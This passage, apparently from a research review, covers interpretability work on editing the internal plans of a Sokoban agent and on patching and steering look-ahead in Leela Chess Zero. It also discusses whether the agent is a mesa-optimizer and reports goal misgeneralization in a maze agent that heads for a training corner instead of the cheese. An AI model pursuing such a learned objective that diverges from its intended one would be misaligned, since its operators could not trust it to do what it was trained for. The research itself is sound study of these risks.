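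With b = 0.6, the long route has no resting point. However far an edit pushes x down, the short route regains the lead once the editing stops. This is the case whenever b is above about 0.53. The table follows three single edits, each made after x has settled:

| Board's support b | Edit | Just after the edit | 1 tick later | 2 ticks | 3 ticks | 4 ticks | 5 ticks | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
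| 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | −1.3 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.57 | −0.74 | −0.85 | −0.91 | −0.93 |
| 0.6 | −1.92 | −0.93 | −0.85 | −0.80 | −0.76 | −0.73 | −0.69 | 0.99 |

In the last row, x stays negative for 11 ticks and becomes positive on the 12th. At three ticks per game step, the long route stays in the lead for more than three steps. An edit that fades can therefore still decide the game, because the agent has time to make a push it can't reverse.

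The size of the edit needed also depends on when it is made. At the start of a level, while x is still near zero, an edit slightly larger than 0.20 is enough to move x past the tipping point. Once x has settled at 0.97, the edit has to be larger than about 1.18.

Repeating an edit has a different effect from making it larger. Subtracting 0.6 from x before every tick turns tanh(2x + 0.6) into tanh(2x − 0.6), as if the board now supported the long route. The only resting point is near −0.99, and x reaches it from any starting value. When the editing stops, b is 0.6 again and x returns to 0.99.

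The winner-takes-all effect resists edits, but it also makes lasting ones possible. If the coefficient of 2 were below 1, x would have a single resting point for any value of b, and no edit could last. Multiplying the coefficient by 1.2, to 2.4, would preserve the long route's resting point until b exceeded about 0.83, so an edit that fades at b = 0.6 in the original model could last. Edits to the real agent might likewise last longer if researchers scaled up its recurrent weights.

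### How the observed edits fit

The model roughly matches two earlier results. One early edit was enough on the level with two equally good walking paths, where b would be close to zero and neither path had a clear lead yet. On the almost empty level, b would be large because the kernels favour straight paths and nothing blocked the simpler route. The agent left the edited route as soon as the editing stopped, and the model would reverse that quickly only if b were about 1 or more.

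Neighbouring squares may also undo an edit at one square through the extension kernels. If an edit changes one arrow in the middle of a rightward path, the square before it still passes on "right" through the forward kernel, and the square after it does so through the backward kernel. The edited direction gets no such support, because no path leads into it or out of it. Marking the whole old route with "never", as Bush and colleagues did at every step on the Shortcut levels, removes the old direction's support from both sides, which would lower b in the toy model.

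Edits towards a deadlock are harder to explain this way. In the model, a strong enough edit always succeeds if it is repeated, but these edits failed even though the researchers reapplied them at every step. The edits may have been too weak to overcome the negative values around walls, or a separate mechanism may block such pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues mention heuristics that prevent deadlocks but do not trace how these heuristics work.

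All these explanations combine findings from separate experiments. The team showed that the kernels extend, prune and select paths during ordinary play. But the editing experiments did not track the path channels tick by tick after an edit ended, or identify the kernels that restored the old plan. Researchers could test this by switching off the backward kernels for a few ticks after an edit at one square. If those kernels restore the old arrow, the edit should last longer.

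The toy model also makes plans look more stable than they are. In a real plan, many squares affect one another, so b would change as the rest of the plan changed. More computation doesn't always bring the agent closer to a settled plan. On one large level, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent succeeded with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more.

### What the long route says about search

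The experiment in which the agent chose a 13-square route over a 7-square one helps show how it compares plans. The team had written both routes into the starting hidden state, leaving out the last two squares of each. The longer route reached the target with a higher activation because the kernels for straight paths had extended it there, and the winner-takes-all mechanism then removed the shorter one. When the team left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, the shorter route won.

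The agent takes the route that reaches the target first, or the one with more activation if both arrive together. It does not seem to compare their lengths. In ordinary play this usually favours short routes, since they take fewer ticks to complete. The researchers gave a long route a head start by writing in most of it. An edit at one square gives a new route almost no head start, which may be another reason such edits often fail.

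The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so choosing the route with six extra pushes also lowers its reward by at least 0.6. A plan evaluation that predicted reward accurately would prefer the shorter route. The loss is small compared with the 10 points for finishing a level, and the evidence comes from a single level with a hidden state that the agent might never produce by itself. But in this case the shortest route and the first to connect are different, so we can tell which one the agent prefers. In ordinary play they are usually the same.

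Researchers disagree about whether this process is search. Bush and colleagues think the agent uses an evaluative search that grows paths from boxes and targets in parallel. Pruning can explain why they saw the agent shift away from blocked routes, since a route that hits a wall loses strength and another can replace it. But the process mainly evaluates whether a route can be completed.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search, partly because they did not find it comparing plans. They also found no clear relationship between how many thinking steps the agent needed on a level and how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. If the agent searched similarly to A*, it should need more steps on levels where A* examines more positions. They acknowledged that it might be searching with a different heuristic.

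Later work on the weights removes part of the reason for this conclusion. Two routes for one box can be active together, at least for a few ticks, and the network has a mechanism for choosing between them. The earlier probes could easily have missed this because they gave only one answer per square. Taufeeque and colleagues argued in 2025 that the strength of the path channels works like a value function, which in a search algorithm estimates how good a position or plan is. Obstacles lower the strength, the extension kernels carry the change along the path, and the network selects the strongest direction.

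This strength is better called value-like than a value, because the same number shows both that a move is part of the plan and how strong the plan is. A route can therefore be strong merely because it is straight or close to completion. The strength also doesn't include the penalty for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason, though an accurate estimate of value shouldn't depend on such details.

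The network also plans for each box separately, while a classical search evaluates positions of the whole board. On one level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the agent endlessly tries to push two boxes onto the same target. The corridor levels showed that it can account for some conflicts between boxes, but it doesn't do so reliably.

The title and abstract that Taufeeque and colleagues published in 2026 are more cautious than the 2025 version. The earlier title included the terms "learned search" and "value function", while the newer abstract describes a "planning-like algorithm", which seems about right. The agent develops several partial routes, drops those that fail and selects among the rest, so it does more than react to the board in fixed ways. But it has not been shown to predict the outcome of each complete plan and choose the best, as the strict definition of search requires.

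### Is the agent a mesa-optimizer?

The disagreement over search also matters for the claim that the agent is a mesa-optimizer. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Training is itself an optimizer, because it searches for network weights that earn a high reward. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is called the mesa-objective.

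The two objectives may differ. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, since either would work in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would skilfully navigate to those objects instead of the doors.

Whether the Sokoban agent is an optimizer depends on its internal computation, because a system can perform well without being an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, does no searching itself and keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a suitable design.

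*Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a post from FAR AI, where the team worked, already called the agent a mesa-optimizer. Its main evidence was the agent's pacing and its gains from thinking steps. A commenter pointed out that the definition requires internal search. The extra time might instead let the agent compute more complex features of the board, as a deeper network without recurrence would.

The analysis of the weights answers much of that objection. Extra ticks lengthen particular routes, remove failed ones and help the network choose between alternatives. From this, Taufeeque and colleagues claimed in 2025 to have found a mesa-optimizer. They pointed to a small difference between its objective and the training reward, since path strength doesn't include the penalty for each step. In a 2026 conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues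 again called the agent a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, but spoke more cautiously of "sort of a value function".

Whether a network counts as a learned optimizer depends on the definition. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, another post from FAR AI, describes a simpler network, a recurrent one trained on 9-by-9 mazes and then run on a 33-by-33 maze. Its outputs at each iteration suggest that it marks the start and the goal with positive values and dead ends with negative ones, then spreads both through the corridors. It continues past a junction only after all but one of the branches have been filled, and the path is what remains at the end. The post calls this network "technically" a learned optimizer because it can connect any two points, but adds that it can pursue only a very limited range of goals.

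The Sokoban agent does considerably more than this. It handles movable boxes, chooses between routes and can revise its plan as the board changes. It least clearly meets the definition's requirement of an explicit objective. Its preference for routes that connect to targets is spread across the encoder, the extension kernels and winner-takes-all, and the team has not found a separate representation of the goal that the network uses to score any plan it is given. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

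So far, researchers have changed the agent's routes and, by scaling the weights, how far it can plan, but not what it plans for. If they could find an edit that made the agent treat a different kind of square as its target on any level, and it then worked out new routes to those squares by itself, they would have much better evidence that it represents an objective separately from its plans.

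## Patching and ablation in Leela Chess Zero

Most edits to Leela damage information about a later move rather than insert a new move. In the main example from Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6 (column g, row 6), where a black pawn has to take it, and then moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. The sacrifice makes sense only because of the rook move, so a network that plays it for that reason needs information about h4.

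### Choosing the corrupted board

For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues needed a second position in which the sacrifice no longer works, but not for a reason that simple rules of thumb would pick up. They used the small network that had failed these puzzles to find such subtle changes. For each position they generated a few hundred corrupted boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept the boards that met three conditions:

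1. Leela gives the original best move a probability below 10%.
2. The small network's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and about 2.2 at 90%.
3. Leela's estimate of the player's chances does not rise much. A large rise often means that an even better move has appeared, such as capturing a queen.

From these they chose the board that changed the small network's move probabilities least. This procedure picks out computations that Leela performs but the small network, with its 390,000 parameters, does not. Those could be look-ahead or recognition of subtler patterns.

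### The square of the third move

The team patched one square in one layer at a time. In the early layers, the altered square mattered most, because the inputs differ only there. In the last layers, the landing square of the first move mattered most, because the network uses that square's vector to score the move. In between, the landing square of the third move became important. In the example, this square is h4, where the two boards are identical, so the network must have computed any difference that appears there by the middle layers.

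In layer 10, patching the third move's square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most damaging of the roughly 61 remaining squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 37%. The average effect across all the remaining squares would be smaller still.

A fall of 1.88 does not always change the move. If the sacrifice starts at 90% probability, it drops to 58%, and Leela still plays it. The averages measure how strongly the network relies on the square, not how often its move changes.

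### Attention heads that connect the moves

Information on h4 can affect the knight move only if it reaches g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect. Each head has 4,096 attention entries, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest entry in L12H12 was the one that brings information from the third move's square to the first move's square.

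The team then zeroed this entry, one of about 1.5 million attention entries that Leela computes per position. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, zeroing the single entry did less damage, so the network must have other routes to the right move. When the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, the other 4,095 entries mattered more than this one.

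Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If a rook is going to land on h4, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from there. To test this, the team blocked all information leaving the third move's square through the heads for the moving piece. They left intact only the entry between the squares where the piece starts and lands, so that the network could still represent the move.

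This test used only puzzles whose solutions continue after the third move, so that move still has consequences to analyse. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of them. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect. The 60% is not comparable with the 10% for L12H12, because this edit removes many entries in more than 20 heads.

### Removing a line and writing one in

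These edits remove a line of play without inserting a chosen replacement. The patched vector comes from a board where the sacrifice fails, so it may carry information that the follow-up does not work, but Jenner and colleagues did not select it to represent a different follow-up. Zeroing an attention entry specifies even less about an alternative. They could predict that the right move would lose probability, but not which move would gain it.

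Patching comes closer to writing a move into the network only in the last layer. Cruz noticed that patching squares outside the solution also did damage there. The square responsible was usually the landing square of the move that Leela prefers on the corrupted board. Patching that square probably raises the move's score directly, much like writing "up" into the Sokoban agent's next-action channels.

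### Effects by type of puzzle

Cruz sorted the puzzles by where the moves land, numbering each square when it first appears. In a 112 puzzle, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, and the third move lands elsewhere. The knight sacrifice on g6 is an example. The effect of patching a later move's square depends on how that move relates to the two before it:

| The last three moves | Three-move puzzle | Five-move puzzle | Effect of patching the last move's square |
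|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, then the player moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| The player captures the piece that has just replied | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

The order is the same for the third and fifth moves, but holds only roughly for the seventh, where the effects are small. Cruz infers that Leela uses similar mechanisms for moves at different distances. The effect in the last row may be weak because such captures are easy to find by rule of thumb and so require less look-ahead.

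The important heads differ too. L12H12 matters most in 112 puzzles, while no single head has a strong effect in 122 or 123 puzzles. In 11223 puzzles, which contain two captures of this kind in a row, L12H12 moves information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. It is more important when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, is more important when it does not. Some groups fit the scheme badly. In 12334 puzzles, for example, L12H12 mostly carries information from the third move, although Cruz expected the fifth. So even when the goal is only to delete a line, an ablation that works well in one kind of position may do almost nothing in another.

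### Two lines at once

Jenner and colleagues studied one line per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. Cruz looked for positions where Leela has two likely lines, and only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met the conditions. Leela had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and the reply and follow-up in each line at least 70%. The player's four moves across the two lines had to land on four different squares, and the solution could not be a checkmate. The corrupted boards had to make both first moves much less attractive, so that they did not favour one line from the start.

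In puzzles with two lines, A and B, patching the landing square of either line's first move consistently raised the log odds of the other's first move. Patching the square of B's third move also often raised the log odds of A's first move, so damaging the later part of one line can push Leela towards the other. L12H12 appeared to carry information from the third move to the first separately within each line. The groups were small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each, and the effects were weaker than for puzzles with one line.

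This is good evidence that Leela represents follow-ups for both moves in the same forward pass. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%. Suppose A and B each have 45% and the other moves share 10%. If an edit halves B's weight before the network rescales the probabilities, A rises to 58% even though its own weight hasn't changed. The network could compute the two lines independently, with one affecting the other only at the output.

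A study of BT4, a newer Leela network, supports the same conclusion. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated each layer with a large set of features. Only a few features are active on any one square, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "one of the player's own pawns is here". For the two most probable moves in a position, the team compared the 100 features that mattered most to each. Of all the features on the two lists, an average of only 7.05% appeared on both. The figure was 1.63% in positions where BT4 strongly preferred one move. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move.

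In Leela, deleting one line of play can leave another largely intact, whereas in the Sokoban agent, channels for competing directions suppress one another while the plan is forming. Researchers can use this to redirect Leela, but only to a move that was already a strong candidate, much like the second route on the Shortcut levels in Sokoban.

### Changing the facts behind a line

Lin and colleagues also made edits that put specific information into the network. In their main example, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 slightly prefers to capture a knight on g7 with a pawn. They edited features that represent facts about the current board:

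| Change | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Remove the feature that marks White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take that pawn off the real board | 91.7% |
| Copy the feature for the black rook's defence from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Block three features from carrying the white bishop's control to h7 | 23.4% |

The rook edit is the clearest example of adding information to the network. It makes the network represent h7 as defended by the black rook, which would make the queen capture a blunder, and the probability of that capture falls as expected. Later features for a queen attack on h7 also weaken, so the edit seems to work through the network's own computation.

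Removing the pawn feature shifts BT4 towards checkmate mostly by lowering the scores of rival moves. The checkmate's score before rescaling rises by about 1.5, while the scores of its two main rivals fall by about 3.1 and 4.2. Lin and colleagues think the pawn had made White's position seem safe enough for quieter play.

The last row shows how redundant the network can be. The three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, do similar work, yet blocking this information in all of them lowers the move's probability by only about five percentage points. Subtracting twice each feature's normal contribution lowered the probability to 0.7%. But subtracting the contribution once already removes the feature, and subtracting it twice leaves a negative amount that may never occur in normal play, so this drop exaggerates how much the move depends on the bishop features.

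Editing the network's representation of the board might be a practical way to change a line, since the later layers work out the consequences. But it is hard to find a fact that supports only that line, because a pawn or a rook's defence can affect many moves at once. These detailed edits also come from a single position.

Lin and colleagues also traced a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by mate from a rook on h4, the same combination as in Jenner and colleagues' example. Features for the rook's attack were active on h4, and features in late layers carried their influence back to g6. Similar look-ahead seems to occur in a second Leela network, but this analysis covers only one such position.

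### When later layers override the answer

Leela can find a winning line and still play something else. Cruz found tentative evidence of this in a hand-built puzzle with two ways to force mate. Leela played neither, but L12H12 still attended mainly to the squares of the two mating lines. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied such cases systematically in the network that Jenner and colleagues used.

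They read out a move after each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers and passing the result to the policy head. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the end. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if Leela would find the rest of the solution after being given the first move.

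Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the earlier tests. Patching again had an unusually large effect at the third move's square. Cutting the single entry in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of forgotten puzzles. In one of them, the cut reduced the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The average effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, but the network was evidently still looking ahead.

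In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward layer can displace it. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, while Leela chooses a quiet move in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues suspect the cause is a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

To test this, they used an older version of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, to score properties such as the threats a player faces. They calculated how much Leela's move probabilities favour each property and found the direction in activation space that most strengthens this preference. They then averaged that direction over positions from ordinary games to get one fixed vector per property and layer, which they could add to or subtract from Leela's activations in any position.

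Subtracting the vector for reducing the opponent's threats at layer 13 gave the best result. On 10,000 general puzzles, this edit let Leela solve 519 that it had previously failed, but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved. The same edit recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Random vectors did much worse.

A preference for safe moves therefore seems to contribute to the override. But the edit also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than preserve answers that earlier layers had already found. It probably makes Leela play riskier moves in general, which helps when the solution is usually a sacrifice. The edit is also large, at half the typical size of the activations in that layer.

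Steering can produce the right output without recreating the internal state that would normally lead to it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found an extreme case in two language-model tasks, where the steering vectors were 26 and 77 times as large as the typical natural change in activations. So recovering a forgotten puzzle is weak evidence that the edit restored the influence of look-ahead. Repeating the L12H12 ablation during steering would help test this, because if the recovered move still depended on look-ahead, the ablation should often make the network lose it again.

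Leela's training does not reward the override. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets, and it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move in forgotten puzzles. The network apparently applies a preference from common positions to rare ones where that preference hurts its play.

A researcher who edits Leela's plan might write a convincing third move into layer 10 and still see no change in play because the last layer rejects the sacrifice. The original experiments could not reveal this obstacle because Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solved. In the Sokoban agent, repeated computation can restore the old plan, whereas in Leela the new plan could remain intact to the end but be outweighed by a different consideration.

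### Why one fixed vector may not suit Leela

Sandmann and colleagues could use the same vector in every position because they wanted a general change in playing style. Editing the network to plan a particular follow-up move may require a different vector for each position, because of the form of the probe that Jenner and colleagues used to read the third move.

Adding a Sokoban probe's weight vector at a square raises the probe's score by the same amount on any board. The Leela probe instead scores a *pair* of squares:

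s = aᵀMb

Here b is the vector at the landing square of the first move, a is the vector at a possible landing square of the third move, and M is the probe's learned matrix. The formula is called bilinear because s is linear in each of a and b when the other is fixed.

Adding a vector v to a changes the score by vᵀMb. For an edit of a given size, the best direction is therefore Mb, which depends on what the network has stored at another square. Suppose the vectors have only two entries and M doubles the first entry and leaves the second alone. The same edit, v = (1, 0), then has quite different effects:

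| b at the first move's square | Best direction Mb | Change in s from adding (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | +2 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | −2 |

The edit inserts the third move on the first board, has no effect on the second board, and works against the move on the third board. A stronger edit would not help because it would only increase the error on the third board.

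Within a single position, b is fixed, so this problem does not arise. A researcher can compute Mb and use it like an ordinary probe vector, including in the constrained edits from Sokoban. With b = (1, 0) and a target score of 4, the smallest edit changes a from (0, 1) to (2, 1). On another board, the researcher has to recompute Mb and the edit with the new b.

The concern that a fixed vector may fail comes from the probe's formula, not from an experiment. If *b* points in roughly the same direction in most positions, one average vector could work reasonably well. The network may also use the information differently from the probe. Jenner and colleagues modelled the probe on L12H12, whose attention scores contain a term of the same form. But those scores only determine how much information passes between two squares. The content of that information depends on *a* through a fixed matrix, so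 a fixed vector could still change it.

Even the right direction might not be enough, because the probe takes the first move as given, whereas a new follow-up is useful mainly if it leads Leela to a different first move. The researcher would then have to use the new move's landing square for b, where Leela may have stored little about how the line continues. Cruz's puzzles with two lines would be a good place to start, because the network already seems to represent a follow-up to each of the two moves.

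### Attempts to steer chess networks

No published experiment seems to have used such an edit to write a chosen line into Leela. Work on steering chess networks in 2026 has aimed at broader changes. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) also explains why a common edit, adding the difference between the average activations for two behaviours, would struggle with a particular line. The paper tests this edit on a simple network that can reach a goal by an upper or a lower route. At the square where the routes divide, the network's activations are the same whichever route it then takes, so the difference there is zero. The activations differ only after the network has chosen a route, so the difference cannot explain the choice.

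Leela has the same problem, because a given position always produces the same activations. A researcher can't record it planning line A in one run and line B in another from the same board. If the runs started from different boards, the activations would reflect every other difference between the positions as well as the difference in plans.

Poupart and colleagues use gradients instead. For each action, they calculate which small change in the activations would make it more likely, then average these changes over the examples, giving more weight to actions that led to more reward. In the two-route test, this raised the probability of the upper route from 43% to 82%, while the difference-based method resulted in 41%.

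They then applied their method to Maia, a family of chess networks that imitate human players of different strengths. They built separate vectors for three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), each from 40 puzzles. On new puzzles, a tactic's own vector made the right move about 1.5 times as likely on average, and all three together made it about 2.2 times as likely. So the vector for pins, for example, may also help with forks. The three vectors probably all push the network towards tactical moves in general, and none of them specifies a sequence of moves.

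*Playing Dumb* (2026) describes a similar approach for Maia-2, a later network in the family, in which researchers amplify features associated with particular chess concepts. These concepts are also properties of a position rather than sequences of moves. The gradient method could in principle target one move in one position by raising that move's probability, but this would not necessarily change what the network represents about the moves that follow.

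## The same tests in other networks

Almost all the Sokoban edits described so far changed one of two DRC(3,3) networks. Both research groups also trained other networks on the game, which helps show whether editable plans depend on that design. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(1,9), a DRC(9,1) and a ResNet with 24 blocks. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) and a ResNet with nine blocks.

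| Network | New unfiltered levels solved | Gain on medium levels from five or six thinking steps | Plan decoded | Plan edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | 84.9% | 0.8 points | Yes | Yes |
| DRC(9,1) | 94.2% | 5.3 points | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet, 24 blocks | – | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |
| DRC(1,1) | 89.4% | 5.8 points | Yes | No scores |
| ResNet, 9 blocks | 97.9% | Not applicable | Yes | No scores |

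### Layers and ticks

DRC(3,3), DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) all make nine layer updates between an observation and a move, but they reuse their weights to different degrees. DRC(1,9) applies a single layer nine times, while DRC(9,1) applies nine different layers once each, which makes it an ordinary stacked recurrent network without extra ticks.

Bush and colleagues repeated their Shortcut edits in DRC(1,9) and DRC(3,3). In DRC(1,9), agent edits were very successful. Box edits succeeded somewhat less often, but still clearly more often than random vectors. The three ranked in the same order in DRC(3,3).

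The edits also worked in DRC(9,1), although the team had to multiply the probe vectors by four. The larger multiple may be needed because the vectors are short compared with the network's activations, not necessarily because the network is harder to edit. Success also depended on the layer. Box-direction becomes readable in layer 6 and agent-direction only in layer 8, and agent edits worked better in the later layers. The team suggests that these layers compute the moves the agent needs to carry out the box routes.

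An agent therefore doesn't need several ticks per game step to have a plan that researchers can edit. In the published examples, however, DRC(9,1) took more game steps than the other two to form a plan. This may be because only layers 6 to 8 hold readable box routes, so a route can grow in only a few of the nine updates. With one tick per step, the network should also have fewer chances to undo an edit before the next move. Nobody has compared how long a single edit lasts in the three designs.

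DRC(1,1) does the least computation, with one layer update per game step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its decoded plans still grow longer and more accurate during thinking steps. It also paces, and giving it thinking steps removed more than 60% of its early cycles, compared with about 75% for DRC(3,3).

The extra time seems to help the two agents in different ways. For DRC(3,3), levels that needed more thinking steps had longer optimal solutions, but for DRC(1,1), solution length did not change with the number of thinking steps. DRC(1,1) may use the time mainly to avoid a bad early push, because waiting doesn't let it build much longer plans. Taufeeque and colleagues report no edits to its plan, but the edits to DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) make it likely that some would work.

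### A network without memory

A ResNet computes everything afresh at each game step, so edits that work in one don't depend on recurrence. Bush and colleagues edited their ResNet after each of its 24 blocks, again multiplying the probes' learned vectors by four. Edits after the first block were very successful on both Agent-Shortcut and Box-Shortcut levels. In later layers, agent edits worked better than box edits, which fits the team's view that the network settles its box routes first.

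The success in the first layer is surprising, because the probes read the plan much better in later layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a rough plan in its lowest layer and then refines it, so a change to the rough plan also affects the later layers. In one of their examples, the plan in the first layer assigns two boxes to the same target, and later layers reassign one of them to a different target.

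A "never" vector from the first layer may partly mean "wall", because that layer mostly describes the current board and the agent never pushes a box off a wall square. Adding the vector along the short route, at four times its learned length, might make the network treat the route as blocked. The agent would then take the long route because the edit changed its representation of the board, without directly changing a plan. Researchers could test this by training a probe for walls in the same layer and adding its vector instead. If the wall vector worked equally well, the original edits would be weaker evidence that the first layer holds a plan.

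As in Leela, a single edit to a ResNet can affect only one move, so the repeated edits had to redirect the agent at every step. Repeated edits can therefore redirect an agent without recurrence, but a plan can persist after the editing stops only in a network with memory.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their own ResNet as having a causal plan representation, but they report only decoding results for it, and their definition of a causal plan also requires successful edits. A probe on all its layers predicted box moves fifty steps ahead with 80% accuracy. The decoded plan improved through the early layers but not from one game step to the next. Their other main findings, that plans improve with more time and that the agent paces to gain time, do not apply to the ResNet because it has nowhere to store a partial plan.

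This ResNet solved 59.4% of medium levels, compared with 28.1% for DRC(1,1) without thinking steps. The ResNet has about three times as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. But the ResNet's results show that a network can play fairly well and hold a readable long-range plan without refining that plan over time.

### Other training runs

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more copies of DRC(3,3), and winner-takes-all in most of them. They labeled the channels in these copies with an automatic rule rather than by hand. For each channel, the rule tests different offsets from the board and both signs of activation, and measures how well the channel predicts moves in each direction. If the AUC exceeds 0.95, the channel gets the corresponding label. On the original network, the rule's labels for box and agent channels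 matched the hand-made ones with an F1 score of 73.7%, so its counts are approximate.

In each of the five networks, the rule found 21 to 31 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels. Every network had both short-term and long-term channels, although one had only two long-term ones.

This training setup therefore seems to reliably lead DRC(3,3) to much the same solution. Taufeeque and colleagues did not report edits to the four extra copies, so it is unknown whether edits to their channels would succeed as often as in the original. The team also warns that a transformer or a convolutional network without recurrence might learn a different algorithm, even for Sokoban.

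### Mini PacMan

Bush and colleagues decoded the plans of their Mini PacMan agent but did not edit them, so there is no causal evidence from a second game. They trained the agent for as long as their main Sokoban agent, in 13-by-13 mazes with four power pills, which let it eat the ghosts for 20 turns.

The Sokoban edits would be difficult to copy in this agent, partly because 1x1 probes predict its movement directions less accurately. The probes predict fairly well whether the agent will visit a square at all, so a researcher could still try to mark squares as ones it won't visit, as in the Agent-Shortcut edits. But the ghosts keep moving, and the agent often changes large parts of its plan and seems to consider several plans at once. It would be hard to tell whether the edit or a ghost had caused a change of route.

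If the agent first chooses a target, such as a power pill or an edible ghost, and then computes a path to it, researchers might have more success editing the target than the path.

### Moving the goal in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) had already tried this in a simpler game, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied an agent that earns reward by reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the trained agent sometimes ignores it and goes to that corner, an example of a problem called goal misgeneralization.

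About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels show where the cheese is. To test whether the agent uses them, the team replaced their activations with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at a fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels influence the move mainly by encoding the cheese's position.

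Mini and colleagues then set one activation, out of 32,768 at that point in the network, to a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the moves on the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the result averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

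These numbers are probabilities per step, not success rates. If every step on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the whole path only about 1.3% of the time, or about 2.6% at 0.695. It could still reach the square after a detour, so these percentages understate how often it got there.

Placing real cheese at the chosen square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways. The agent was also drawn to the top-right corner, so the further a square was from the path to that corner, the harder it was to send the agent there.

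The team also calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it made the agent largely ignore the cheese, while adding it had little effect. The vector worked in another maze only if the cheese was in roughly the same place. Turner, Mini and others soon tried similar vectors in language models, an early example of activation steering.

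### Why a new goal can produce a whole route

Suppose five squares are in a row, with the goal on square 5 and an arrow pointing right on each of the first four. If a researcher turns only the arrow on square 3 to the left, an agent that starts on square 1 walks to square 3 and then moves back and forth between squares 2 and 3 indefinitely. To create a consistent route to square 1, the researcher would have to turn all the arrows between the agent and that square.

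Now suppose the network computes each arrow from the position of the goal. The researcher then only has to move the goal to square 1, and the network uses the new position to compute all the arrows, producing a route that leads there and avoids the walls.

For this to work, the edit has to come before the network computes the route, and nothing can restore the old goal afterward. The second condition would be hard to meet in a DRC. If researchers moved a target only in the channels that mark targets, the encoder would still start paths from the target's old position at every tick. They could also change the encoded board, but that would be almost the same as showing the agent a different level, and they would learn little about its internal goals.

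Editing a goal also gives less control over the route. On the Shortcut levels, both routes can lead to the same target, so moving the target would not determine which one the agent takes.

### Choosing between several goals

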